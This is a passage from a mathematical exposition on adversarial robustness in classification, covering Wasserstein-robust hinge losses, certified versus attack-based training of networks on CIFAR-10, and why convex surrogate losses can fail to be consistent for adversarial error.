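With a budget per case, the shift is inside the maximum, so a case with a large enough margin has zero loss. An average budget puts the shift outside the maximum, where it is added to the loss in full however large the margins are. The table compares the two for ρ = r and a shift of 1, when every case in the population has the same margin.

| Margin of every case | Ordinary hinge loss | Worst average loss, budget per case | Worst average loss, average budget |
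|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is never smaller than the one before it, because if every case moves by at most r, the average move is also at most r. A classifier with a small loss under the average budget therefore also has a small loss under the per-case budget, but the reverse is not always true.

The expression with the shift outside has the form of a support vector machine's usual objective, a hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who may move n training cases by a total distance of at most c, or c/n on average. They proved that if no linear classifier gets every training case right, the largest possible sum of hinge losses has exactly this form, the ordinary sum plus c‖w‖*.

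The proof first bounds the rise in hinge loss, then shows that the adversary can reach the bound. Moving a case by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖*, so the total rise is at most c‖w‖*. To reach this bound, the adversary picks a case that the classifier already gets wrong, which the condition guarantees exists for every classifier. The hinge loss of that case is on the sloping part, so moving it further to the wrong side raises the loss by ‖w‖* per unit of distance. Spending the whole budget there adds exactly c‖w‖*, so an adversary who may move only one case can raise the loss just as much as one who may move many.

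If some linear classifier separates the data, the formula is only an upper bound. Tripling the weights in the running example to (9, 12) makes both margins 1.5 and the dual norm 15. With an average budget of 0.02, the adversary can move one of the two points by 0.04. This lowers that point's margin to 0.9 and gives an average loss of 0.05, while the formula gives 0.3.

In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) remove the separability condition by using the Wasserstein ball, in which an adversary can move part of the probability at a point and leave the rest. They prove the formula for any convex loss with bounded slope, with the penalty multiplied by the largest slope, which is 1 for the hinge loss. They leave out the constant b, but the argument still holds with it because moving the features does not change b.

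The extra loss in their worst case comes from moving a very small share of the population very far. The adversary moves a share γ of the population a distance of ρ/γ, then lets γ shrink towards zero. In the example with tripled weights, the average loss is 0.3 - 0.5γ, which approaches 0.3 as γ shrinks. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also prove that the Wasserstein worst case is at least as bad as moving whole training cases, and that the two are equal under a condition like that of Xu and colleagues.

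The adversary can move a sliver of the data arbitrarily far only if the features are unbounded. When they are bounded, as pixel intensities are, ρ‖w‖* is an upper bound on the extra loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex program for the exact value when the permitted inputs form a closed convex set. They also allow the adversary to flip labels, with a penalty κ per flip. The simple formula corresponds to an infinite penalty, which assumes that every recorded label is correct. They consider this assumption untenable in most applications.

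People sometimes confuse the two budgets. Bao and colleagues describe the result of Xu and colleagues as an equivalence between the ordinary regularised machine and one trained with a budget for each case, but the budget in the theorem limits the sum of the moves. The difference can be large, because if each of n cases could move by c, the total would be nc. Xu and colleagues call a budget per case overly conservative when the disturbances are noise. They point to earlier experiments in which the ordinary regularised machine often did better than one trained with a budget per case.

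They also derive a guarantee for data that nobody moves. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, then for any c > 0 the error on new cases is at most the average training hinge loss, plus c times the Euclidean length of w, plus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. The proof treats the new cases as a disturbed copy of the training cases. With enough data, we can pair nearly every new case with a training case that has the same label and is within distance c. The proof divides the region into small cells and needs many cases per cell, so with more than a handful of features the last term is small only if the training set is enormous.

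### When the adversary counts mistakes

Moving a small fraction of the population very far can raise the average hinge loss substantially, but it causes few errors. An adversary with an average budget who wants to cause as many errors as possible moves cases only as far as the boundary, starting with the closest. In the running example, both points are 0.1 from the boundary. With an average budget of 0.05, the adversary can move one of them across, which makes the error 1/2. With a budget of 0.05 for each case, neither point can reach the boundary, so the adversarial error is 0.

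Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, worked out which loss corresponds to this adversary. They assume again that labels stay fixed and that features can go anywhere. For linear classifiers, minimising the worst zero-one error in the Wasserstein ball is then equivalent to minimising

average of min{1, max{0, 1 - y f(x)}} + ρ‖w‖*.

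The function inside the average is the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. A case that is already misclassified has a loss of 1, however far it is on the wrong side, because the adversary gains nothing more by moving it.

The ramp loss is never larger than the hinge loss, so the hinge loss plus ρ‖w‖* is also an upper bound on the worst error. The bound depends on the scale of the weights, though the worst error does not. With ρ = 0.05, doubling the weights from (3, 4) to (6, 8) lowers the bound from 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the worst error.

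The ceiling makes the loss non-convex. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that on a finite data set with a small enough ρ, the best classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes and, among classifiers that do so, has the widest margin on the cases it gets right. Finding it exactly is therefore at least as hard as minimising the number of training errors, which is NP-hard.

Their experiments suggest that typical data can be easier. They smoothed the ramp loss and ran a standard descent method from 20 random starting points on linearly separable data. With enough training cases (about 800 to 1,600 for five features and 6,400 to 12,800 for forty), every start led to the same solution. They also prove that for some spherically symmetric populations with perfectly separable labels, the objective has only one stationary point, the global minimum.

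In another experiment, they flipped the labels of about 5%, 10% or 15% of 10,000 training cases and moved those cases farther from the true boundary. The hinge classifier's test error rose steeply with the share of flipped labels, while the ramp classifier's stayed much more stable. Distant mislabelled points hurt convex losses in the same way on unshifted data. The result is more direct evidence that the ramp loss resists bad training data than that it resists an adversary who moves inputs after training, though the inputs closest to the boundary were also, on average, at least as far from it with the ramp classifier as with the hinge classifier.

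### What neural networks lose

A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs linearly and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The first step of the derivation still works, because the worst move is still the one that lowers the margin most. The second step fails because a move's effect on the score now depends on the starting point, and no single norm of the weights gives the largest effect. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard.

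Some special cases still have a formula. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows that if the adversary moves the input to the final linear layer, the shift is again the budget times a dual norm. But this budget limits changes to the network's internal representation, and a small change to an image may cause a large change there. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) gives an exact formula for the hinge loss in a convex reformulation of networks with one hidden layer.

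Kernel methods are an intermediate case, since their score is linear in a transformed version of the input. Xu and colleagues bound how far the transformed version can shift when the input moves. For the Gaussian kernel exp(-‖x - x'‖²), a move of 0.1 shifts it by about 0.14. Using that number as the budget in the linear formula gives an upper bound, which may be loose because many points in the transformed space do not correspond to any input.

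For deep networks, the usual substitute is adversarial training. An algorithm such as projected gradient descent starts near the original input and repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, returning to the permitted region whenever it leaves. Training then lowers the loss at the point where the search ended. Since that point is only one of the permitted ones, its loss cannot exceed the true maximum:

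loss found by the attack ≤ worst loss ≤ certified bound.

A small loss on the left therefore gives no upper bound on the adversarial error, because the search may have missed a worse point. As a result, according to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), defences of this kind carry no formal guarantee, and the evidence for them is only as strong as the attacks they have withstood.

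Certified training uses the right-hand side. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, starts from the range each input feature can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The final ranges include every score the adversary could produce, so the worst margin they allow gives an upper bound on the loss. For a linear classifier with a maximum-norm budget, this method gives exactly the shift k. With more layers, the bound becomes loose because the method treats related units as if they could vary independently. If two units both equal an input that ranges from -1 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of -2 to 2.

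Relaxations that track such relations are tighter, but Melis and colleagues report that training with them consistently works less well than training with intervals. They cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Recent methods mix an attack loss with an interval bound. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss, so a separate verification program has to certify the trained network input by input.

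Melis and colleagues compare networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks minimise the cross-entropy loss, a relative of the logistic loss, but the inequality above holds for cross-entropy too. The adversary may change every pixel value by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its full range. Attacked accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a strong, standard set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the verifier proves the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.

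| Network | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Trained against attacks | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true accuracy under the worst permitted change lies between the last two columns. With the smaller budget, the network trained for certification is therefore wrong on between 31.6% and 34.9% of the test images. For the network trained against attacks, the error could be between 27.6% and nearly 100%. It may well be the more robust of the two, since it does better against all the attacks in the set combined, but nobody has proved it. The figure of about 0% is rough. It means the verifier proved none of the first ten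 images safe within a time limit of 1,000 seconds, which doesn't show that an attack on them would succeed.

Obtaining the certificate lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 9.5 percentage points with the smaller budget and 19.9 points with the larger one. A linear classifier requires neither an attack nor a relaxation, because computing its worst loss takes no longer than computing a norm.

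## Why convex surrogates can fail to minimise adversarial error

The average adversarial hinge loss is never below the adversarial error, so a small average loss guarantees a small error. On some populations, however, no classifier has a small average loss, and this upper bound is of little use. Minimising the loss may then not give the lowest achievable error, even when the population has only a single input.

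### A population at a single point

Suppose that every input is x = 0 and the two labels are equally likely. Any prediction at 0 is wrong half the time, so no classifier has an error below 1/2. A constant classifier achieves 1/2 even against an adversary, because moving the input does not change its score.

Now take f(x) = w·x, with b = 0 and some nonzero w. The score at 0 is 0, so the adversarial hinge loss is 1 + k for either label, and the adversarial hinge risk is

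1 + r‖w‖*.

No linear classifier has a risk below 1. For any w and b, the losses on the two labels are at least 1 - b + k and 1 + b + k, which average to 1 + k. As w shrinks towards zero, the risk of f(x) = w·x therefore tends to this minimum. But the adversarial error stays at 1, because however small w is, the adversary can move a positive case to a score of -k and a negative case to a score of k, making the classifier wrong on both.

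With Euclidean distance and r = 0.2, the weights (0.03, 0.04) give a hinge risk of 1.01, and weights a tenth of that size give 1.001. The adversarial error is 1 in both cases. The hinge risk is still an upper bound on the error, but consistency fails because the excess risk goes to zero as the weights shrink, while the excess error stays at 1/2.

Adding 0.5 to the score of the first of these classifiers leaves its hinge risk at 1.01. The score then stays between 0.49 and 0.51 wherever the adversary moves the input, so the error is only 1/2. Adding any constant between -1.01 and 1.01 gives the same risk, so an optimiser that compares classifiers by their hinge risk might stop at a good one or a bad one.

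### The argument for every convex loss

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama prove in the corrigendum to their 2020 paper that no convex function φ of the margin is calibrated for adversarial error over linear classifiers with b = 0 and weights of Euclidean length 1. They prove this by considering one input at a time.

With weights of length 1, the shift k equals r. Let a be the score at some input and η the probability that its label is positive. If a is above r, the adversary cannot change the decision, and the classifier is wrong only when the label is negative, which has probability 1 - η. If a is below -r, the classifier is wrong with probability η. If a lies between -r and r, the adversary can cause an error whatever the label, so the probability of error is 1.

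If an input is farther than r from the origin, scores outside this band are possible. When η = 1/2, the lowest conditional error is then 1/2, while every score in the band has a conditional error of 1. The conditional risk of a calibrated loss must therefore exceed its minimum by at least a fixed positive amount throughout the band. At η = 1/2, this risk is half of φ(a) + φ(-a), so the smallest value of the sum within the band must be strictly greater than its smallest value over all possible scores.

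A convex loss cannot meet this condition. Zero is the midpoint of a and -a, so convexity gives

φ(0) + φ(0) ≤ φ(a) + φ(-a).

The sum is smallest at a = 0, which is in the middle of the band.

The table shows the sum for several losses, with r = 0.2. The ramp loss here falls linearly from 1 at margin -1 to 0 at margin 1, and the sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))).

| Loss | Sum at a = 0 | Sum at a = 0.5 | Sum at a = 1 |
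|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial zero-one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial hinge | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2.26 | 3.09 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of the exponential losses on the two labels is lowest at scores near zero, which are the worst ones against an adversary. For the hinge loss, this sum is the same at every score from 0 to 1. The ramp and sigmoid losses are not convex and are calibrated for ordinary error, but their sums are also constant, because a change in score lowers the loss on one label by exactly as much as it raises the loss on the other. The capped hinge loss that Ho-Nguyen and Wright call a ramp is also not convex, but it starts to fall only at margin 0, so its sum drops from 2 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 1, as the argument requires.

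### Which theorem covers which loss

Researchers have proved impossibility results for two easily confused kinds of loss. A margin loss φ(y f(x)), such as the ordinary hinge loss, uses the score only at the original input. A worst-case loss, such as the adversarial hinge loss, is the largest value of φ over all permitted moves of the input.

For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, the distinction hardly matters. If φ never increases with the margin, its worst-case version is φ(y f(x) - r), which is also convex in the margin, so Bao and colleagues' theorem covers both. If the length of the weights can vary, the amount subtracted from the margin can vary too, and the worst-case loss no longer depends on the margin alone.

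*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) treats margin losses and worst-case losses separately and extends the results to other classes of classifiers. Its general theorems assume that, for some input, one classifier in the class is positive on the whole permitted region around that input and another is negative on the whole region. For margin losses, they also assume that some classifier scores exactly zero at that input. For worst-case losses, they also assume that φ is non-increasing and that the class contains the zero function. Linear classifiers with unrestricted w and b meet these conditions, so the adversarial hinge loss is not calibrated over them either. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves the worst-case result for all measurable functions and also covers the ramp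 and sigmoid losses.

| Loss | Class of classifiers | Where proved |
|---|---|---|
| Convex margin loss | Linear, with b = 0 and weights of length 1 | Bao and colleagues, Theorem 13 |
| Convex margin loss | The same linear class, generalised linear models, networks with one hidden layer, all measurable functions | *A Finer Calibration Analysis*, Theorem 8 and Corollary 9 |
| Worst case of a convex, non-increasing loss | The same four classes, and any other that meets the conditions above | *A Finer Calibration Analysis*, Theorems 10 and 11 |
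| Worst case of a convex loss | All measurable functions | Meunier and colleagues, Corollary 3.1 |
| Worst case of the ramp or sigmoid loss | All measurable functions | Meunier and colleagues, Corollary 3.2 |

A generalised linear model applies a non-decreasing function to w·x and then adds a constant. The result for these models needs a mild condition on how large the constant can be.

Meunier and colleagues' proof uses the point-mass example but allows arbitrary functions instead of only linear ones. They fix an input x whose two labels are equally likely and consider a function that is -1/n at x and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary can reach both values, so the adversarial error is 1 for every n. With the hinge loss, the worst-case loss is 1 + 1/n for either label, which tends to the minimum of 1 as n grows. With the ramp and sigmoid losses, the worst-case loss tends to φ(0) = 1/2, which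 is also the minimum for those losses.

Whether a surrogate is calibrated can depend on the class of classifiers. With weights of length 1, the worst-case sigmoid loss is an ordinary sigmoid shifted by r, and Bao and colleagues show that any positive shift makes the sigmoid calibrated over that class. This advantage disappears if the weights can shrink, because the shift shrinks with them.

Convex losses can fail under adversarial shift however a score of exactly zero is counted. Bao and colleagues, and Awasthi and colleagues in both their papers, count it as wrong for either label. Meunier and colleagues object that this convention makes every convex loss inconsistent even without an adversary, which would contradict the classical theorem for unshifted data. When all inputs are at one point and the two labels are equally likely, the zero function minimises any convex loss, but its error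 under this convention is 1 instead of 1/2. The functions with values ±1/n and the linear classifiers with small weights, however, are wrong under either convention, because the adversary moves the score strictly to the wrong side of zero.

Zhong gives a quantitative version of these results. For most common hypothesis classes, the worst-case versions of convex losses, and of symmetric losses such as the sigmoid, have no non-trivial H-consistency bound for adversarial error that holds on all populations.

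### From one input to a whole population

Calibration is necessary for consistency, because a population can consist of a single input. On unshifted data, calibration is also sufficient when the classifier can be any measurable function. Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibration is also sufficient for adversarial error over linear classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues disproved the claim in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and the corrigendum withdrew it. The corrigendum also corrected the definition of calibration, which had compared the risk at an input with the lowest risk at any input.

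The classical proof works because an unrestricted function can take the best score at each input independently of the others, so the minimizability gap is zero. But adversarial error depends on the scores at every point within r of an input, and nearby inputs share some of those points, so the scores generally can't be chosen for each input independently.

At any one input, the lowest conditional error is the same with or without an adversary, since a classifier can keep the same score over the whole permitted region. The lowest error over the population can rise, however, when two regions overlap. In the running example, the two inputs have opposite labels, and with r = 0.2 the adversary can move either one to the origin. Any classifier assigns only one label to the origin, so it is wrong on at least half the population. The lowest conditional error is 0 at each input but the lowest error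 over the population is 1/2, so the minimizability gap is 1/2, even over all measurable functions.

Calibration restricts only classifiers whose conditional surrogate risk is close to the minimum. In this example, no classifier is close to the minimum at both inputs, so calibration does not determine which classifier has the lowest overall risk.

Awasthi and colleagues give a counterexample for linear classifiers, with inputs spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. All inputs on the right half are positive. On the left half, all inputs in the lower quarter of the circle and three-quarters of those in the upper quarter are negative. The budget is 0.707. The weight vector w has length 1 and b = 0, so only the direction of w can vary.

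A positive case is safe from the adversary only if it lies within 45° of w, and a negative case only if it lies within 45° of the opposite direction. These two arcs cover half of the circle, so the adversary can always cause errors on the other half. The best w points at 45°, the middle of the upper right quarter. The safe arcs then contain only correctly labelled cases, and the adversarial error is 50%.

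The hinge loss has a different minimiser. Margins here never exceed 1, so the loss is 1 - y w·x, plus a constant if we include the shift. Its average is lowest when w points in the direction of the average of yx, at about 8°. The safe arc for negative cases then extends 37° into the upper left quarter, where a quarter of the labels are positive, and the adversarial error rises to 52.6%. The average loss also includes cases that the adversary defeats anyway. Most of those in the upper left quarter are negative, so turning w away from them lowers the average loss.

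A sigmoid loss shifted by 0.2 is calibrated for this class, but its minimiser also points at about 8° and has nearly the same error. Awasthi and colleagues count a ramp loss with the same shift as calibrated too. But under the corrected definition, the ramp loss is calibrated only if its shift lies between 1 - r and 1 + r, and 0.2 is too small for this budget.

The difference of 2.6 percentage points is modest, and the class is narrow. It excludes constant classifiers, although always predicting positive would give an adversarial error of only 44%. But Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, for this class and without assumptions about the population, no continuous margin loss is consistent for adversarial error, whether or not it is convex. The worst-case versions of continuous, non-increasing losses are not consistent either. For the proof, they label points in a disk with a linear classifier,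 then flip labels at rates that differ between regions. They choose the rates so that the original classifier still has the lowest adversarial error but the surrogate's minimiser is far from it.

### Does the failure require exactly even labels?

At a single input, the failure requires labels split exactly in half, which real labels hardly ever are. Suppose the population is again at x = 0, but a share η of the labels is positive. A classifier that the adversary defeats on both labels has a loss of at least 1 on each, so its hinge risk is at least 1. The lowest risk is 1 - |2η - 1|, which a constant classifier attains, so the defeated classifier has an excess risk of at least |2η - 1|.

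| Share of positive labels | Lowest adversarial hinge risk | Least excess risk when the adversary always succeeds | Excess adversarial error in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With 51% positive labels, minimising the hinge risk eventually gives the right answer, but the classifier may be wrong on every case until the excess risk falls below 0.02. Meunier and colleagues prove that, at a single input, minimising the loss can fail only when the labels are evenly split, provided the loss is non-increasing and calibrated for ordinary error.

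In a larger population, the adversary can create a tie that is not in the data. The running example has no uncertain labels. With r = 0.2, the weights (0.03, 0.04) give both cases a margin of 0.005, which the adversary can reduce by 0.01, so the adversarial hinge risk is 1.005. As the weights shrink towards zero, this risk approaches its minimum of 1, but the adversarial error stays at 1, whereas a constant classifier has an error of 1/2.

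This example still depends on the two groups being equally large. If 60% of the population were at the positive input, the lowest hinge risk would be 0.8, but any classifier that the adversary always defeats would have a hinge risk of at least 1. The relevant balance is between groups of cases that the adversary can bring together, even if the label at each original input is certain.

Restricting the class of classifiers can cause a failure even when no input has a tie between positive and negative labels. In the circle example, the share of positive labels at every input is 0, 1/4 or 1. Awasthi and colleagues also construct a population that a linear classifier can label with no adversarial error. The positive cases lie on a vertical line segment at horizontal position 0.109, from height 0 to about 0.99, and the negative cases are their mirror image through the origin. The classifier with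 w = (1, 0) gives every case a margin of 0.109, slightly more than the adversary's reach of r = 0.1.

Among weight vectors of length 1, the hinge minimiser points 78° away from this direction because using the height gives most cases a much larger margin. It labels every unmoved input correctly, but it gives cases with heights near zero margins of only about 0.02, and its adversarial error is about 8%.

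This failure occurs because the weights have a fixed length. If the weights can grow, w = (112, 0) gives every case a margin of 12.2. The shift reduces that margin by at most 11.2, leaving at least 1, so the adversarial hinge loss is zero. Since this loss is an upper bound on adversarial error, any classifier that reaches this minimum has no adversarial error.

### What the theorems imply for a particular dataset

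The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that would hold for every population. Such a guarantee fails if, for even one population, a sequence of classifiers can approach the minimum surrogate risk without approaching the minimum adversarial error. The theorems therefore do not imply that minimising a convex loss on a given dataset will produce a bad classifier, or that a non-convex loss will produce a better one. The upper bound also still holds.

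The difference can be noticeable in simulations. Bao and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to a two-dimensional artificial dataset with a budget of 0.1. With a shifted hinge loss, 10.4% of the inputs were within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% for a shifted ramp loss, but the hinge classifier made fewer mistakes on unmoved inputs. One artificial dataset is not enough to tell how often this happens elsewhere.

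Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a calibrated loss may help explain why neural networks are much less accurate under attack than on unaltered inputs. Their experiments do not test this, since they use linear classifiers on simulated points in the plane. Even a perfect training method can leave a gap between the two accuracies, as in the running example with r = 0.2.

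## Conditions and losses under which adversarial error is controlled

The impossibility theorems show that no convex loss controls adversarial error on every population. To get a guarantee, one can either keep the hinge loss and make an assumption about the population, or switch to a loss that heavily penalizes scores near zero.

The simplest assumption is that some classifier has no adversarial error at all. A classifier that scores 1 or -1 with the same decisions then has an adversarial hinge loss of zero on every case, so the lowest possible hinge risk is zero. The excess hinge risk is therefore the hinge risk itself, which is never below the adversarial error, and so

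excess adversarial error ≤ excess adversarial hinge risk.

Meunier and colleagues prove consistency on such populations for any margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* adds that, for a loss φ, the excess error is at most the excess risk divided by φ(0), and φ(0) = 1 for the hinge loss. The assumption on the population holds if the positive and negative cases are more than 2r apart. The running example meets this assumption for r = 0.05 but not for r = 0.2.

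### Labels that stay away from even odds

Most real data contain some label noise, so no classifier is perfect. If the population is still at the single point x = 0 but now has 80% positive labels, the constant score 1 has a hinge risk of 0.4 and an error of 20%. The adversary can still make f(x) = w·x misclassify every example for any nonzero w, but the hinge risk of that classifier stays above 1 however small w is. This is more than 0.6 above the minimum, so a sequence of classifiers whose hinge risk approaches 0.4 must eventually stop including such classifiers.

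Zhong turns this observation into a bound for any population that satisfies the Massart noise condition, under which η(x) is always at least β away from 1/2. For linear classifiers whose constant b may be as large as 1, the bound is

adversarial error(f) - best in class ≤ (1 + 2β)/(4β) × [hinge risk(f) - best in class + M].

The hinge risk here is adversarial, and M is its minimizability gap, the added risk from having to use one classifier for all inputs. If the largest value b can reach is some B below 1, the right side is also divided by B.

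The factor (1 + 2β)/(4β) comes from comparing excess error with excess hinge risk at a single input. Write u for the distance between η and 1/2, and suppose the adversary can make the classifier wrong on either label. The conditional error is then 1, while the lowest possible is 1/2 - u, so the excess error is 1/2 + u. The excess hinge risk is at least |2η - 1| = 2u. The ratio of excess error to excess hinge risk is therefore at most (1 + 2u)/(4u), which is largest at the smallest allowed value, u = β. If the classifier instead picks the less likely label throughout the permitted region, the excess error is 2u and the excess hinge risk is at least 2u, so a factor of 1 is enough.

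With 80% positive labels, β = 0.3 and the factor is 4/3. There is only one input, so M = 0. The defeated classifiers have an excess risk approaching 0.6, and the bound approaches 4/3 × 0.6 = 0.8, which equals their excess error, so no smaller factor would work for this population. The factor is 1 when labels are certain, 3 when β = 0.1, and 25.5 when β = 0.01.

### Noise after the attack

The gap M can make this bound useless. In the running example with r = 0.2, the labels are certain, so β = 1/2 and the factor is 1. But the lowest adversarial hinge risk of any linear classifier is 1, while choosing a separate constant at each point would bring it to 0, so M = 1. The full form of Zhong's bound also adds the gap for adversarial error, here 1/2, to the left side. A classifier that reaches the minimum hinge risk could still have an excess error of 1/2, which is what happens as the weights shrink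 to zero.

The noise condition does not help because it describes the data before the adversary moves them, so a better condition describes the moved data. Suppose the adversary moves first, without seeing the classifier, and the learner then picks the best classifier for the moved data. An optimal attack is a set of moves that leaves the learner with the highest error. Pydi and Jog proved in 2021 that this error equals the lowest adversarial error in the usual game, where the learner chooses the classifier first. In the running example, an optimal attack moves both points to the origin, where the two labels are equally likely.

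*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds*, by Natalie Frank, assumes that some optimal attack leaves the probability of a positive label at least α away from 1/2 at every attacked input. (The attack must be optimal for the surrogate loss, and Frank proves that any such attack is also optimal for the error.) Let C(η) be the lowest conditional risk of the loss φ when a share η of the labels is positive. Then for every measurable f,

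excess adversarial error ≤ 2.62/(φ(0) - C(1/2 - α)) × excess adversarial risk,

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For the hinge loss, C(1/2 - α) = 1 - 2α, so the factor is about 1.31/α. No gap term appears, because the optimal attack already accounts for inputs that the adversary can bring together.

The proof compares the adversary's best response to f with the optimal attack. The difficult cases are those that f classifies correctly after the optimal attack but incorrectly after the best response. If f has a high score at the optimally attacked input, the best response raises the loss by a fixed amount because it brings the score down to zero or below. If the score there is close to zero, the conditional risk is already well above its minimum because the labels are not evenly split. Either way, a mistake adds a fixed amount of excess risk. Setting the threshold between high and low scores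 so that the two amounts are equal gives the constant 2.62, which Frank says may not be the best possible.

If 60% of the population in the running example is at the positive point, moving everyone to the origin gives α = 0.1 and a factor of 13.1. The true ratio for classifiers that the adversary always defeats is about 3, so the bound is correct but loose. Frank's example has inputs spread evenly over two intervals, with 25% positive labels in the left interval and 75% in the right. If the intervals are at least 2r apart, the adversary's optimal attack leaves every input in place, so α = 1/4. The factor is then 5.2 for the hinge loss and 19.5 for the exponential loss.

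It is an open question which properties of the original data would guarantee this condition, except in the case of perfect robust separation.

### When the best robust classifier is unique

The condition on α is stronger than consistency needs. For populations whose inputs have a probability density, Frank (2024) found in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent for adversarial error if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique, in a certain sense.

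Requiring literal uniqueness would be too strict, since an optimal classifier stays optimal when its decision changes at a few irrelevant inputs. Frank treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that matches both of them wherever they agree is also optimal. Uniqueness "up to degeneracy" means that all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

The condition can depend on the budget r. Suppose two equally common groups have Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1, and the positive group has mean 1 and the negative group mean -1. With r = 0.5, the best classifier has its boundary at 0 and an adversarial error of 31%. Because it is unique, minimising the hinge risk over all functions leads to it. With r = 1.5, a boundary at 0 has an adversarial error of 69%, while accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are both optimal, with an error of 50%. These two classifiers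 disagree at every input, so they would be equivalent only if every classifier were optimal. The classifier with its boundary at 0 is not, so the condition fails.

The hinge loss then fails. As w shrinks towards zero from above, the hinge risk of f(x) = wx approaches 1, the lowest possible value, but the adversarial error stays at 69%. This population has a smooth density, so the failure is not limited to point masses. The behaviour changes at r = 1, half the distance between the means. Below that budget, the optimal attack moves each group towards the other by r, and the two labels are equally likely at only one input, which has probability zero. At r = 1, the two groups coincide and the labels are equally likely everywhere. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* states that, in general, the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack puts zero probability on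 inputs where the labels are equally likely.

If the groups have the same mean but different variances, the best classifier is unique for every budget r. However large r is, cases far enough from the mean belong almost entirely to the higher-variance group, so the best classifier is never constant. It assigns a wide central interval to the lower-variance group and the rest to the higher-variance group.

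The best robust classifier may not be unique, even when the budget is small and the best classifier for unmoved data is unique. Frank cites a population where this happens for any r above zero. The available method for finding all the optimal classifiers works for inputs with one feature. Checking the uniqueness condition with more features is an open problem, so for most real data sets, users cannot yet tell whether the theorem's condition for the hinge loss to work is met.

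Uniqueness also gives a weaker rate than the condition on α. In the example with r = 0.5, the label probabilities pass continuously through 1/2, so no positive α works. Frank's 2025 bound for this situation depends on H(z), the probability that an optimal attack leaves a case at an input where η is within z of 1/2. (If that function is not concave, H is the smallest concave function above it.) For the hinge loss, an excess risk of s guarantees an excess adversarial error of at most

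s + 6√(-2e H(s/6) ln(2H(s/6))),

as long as s is small. The bound shrinks to zero with s, but slowly. Suppose the two Gaussian groups have standard deviation 1 and means 1.4 apart, and r = 0.2. Frank's estimate for H is then 16z. An excess hinge risk of 0.0001 gives a bound of 63%, which is nearly useless, and an excess risk of one in a million gives 8%. This is roughly a square-root rate. For the exponential loss it is roughly a fourth-root rate, because the conversion from excess loss to excess error adds another square root. Frank attributes some of the constants to the method of proof, and nobody has determined the best possible rates.

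### Losses that penalise scores near zero

The other route makes no assumption about the population. The ρ-margin loss is

min{1, max{0, 1 - y f(x)/ρ}}.

The ramp loss equals 1 at margins of zero or less, then falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ. With ρ = 1, it is the capped hinge loss that Ho-Nguyen and Wright used. For a linear classifier, its worst-case version replaces y f(x) with y f(x) - k, as for the hinge. This worst-case loss is 1 whenever the adversary succeeds, so its average is still an upper bound on the adversarial error.

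Meunier and colleagues propose a family they call shifted odd losses. Take a continuous, non-increasing function ψ with ψ(-t) = -ψ(t), strictly decreasing near zero and never below some -λ. For a positive number τ, the loss at margin m is

λ + ψ(m - τ).

The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)) is 1/2 plus an odd function, so shifting it right by τ gives a member of the family, 1/(1 + exp(m - τ)).

On the single-point population with even labels, these losses behave quite differently from the hinge. Under the ρ-margin loss, f(x) = w·x has loss 1 on both labels for any nonzero w, however small, so shrinking the weights leaves the risk at 1. The minimum risk is 1/2, which a constant score of ρ achieves with loss 0 on the positive cases and 1 on the negative ones. Under the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, scores near zero have loss of about 0.73, and a confident constant score has average loss close to 1/2.

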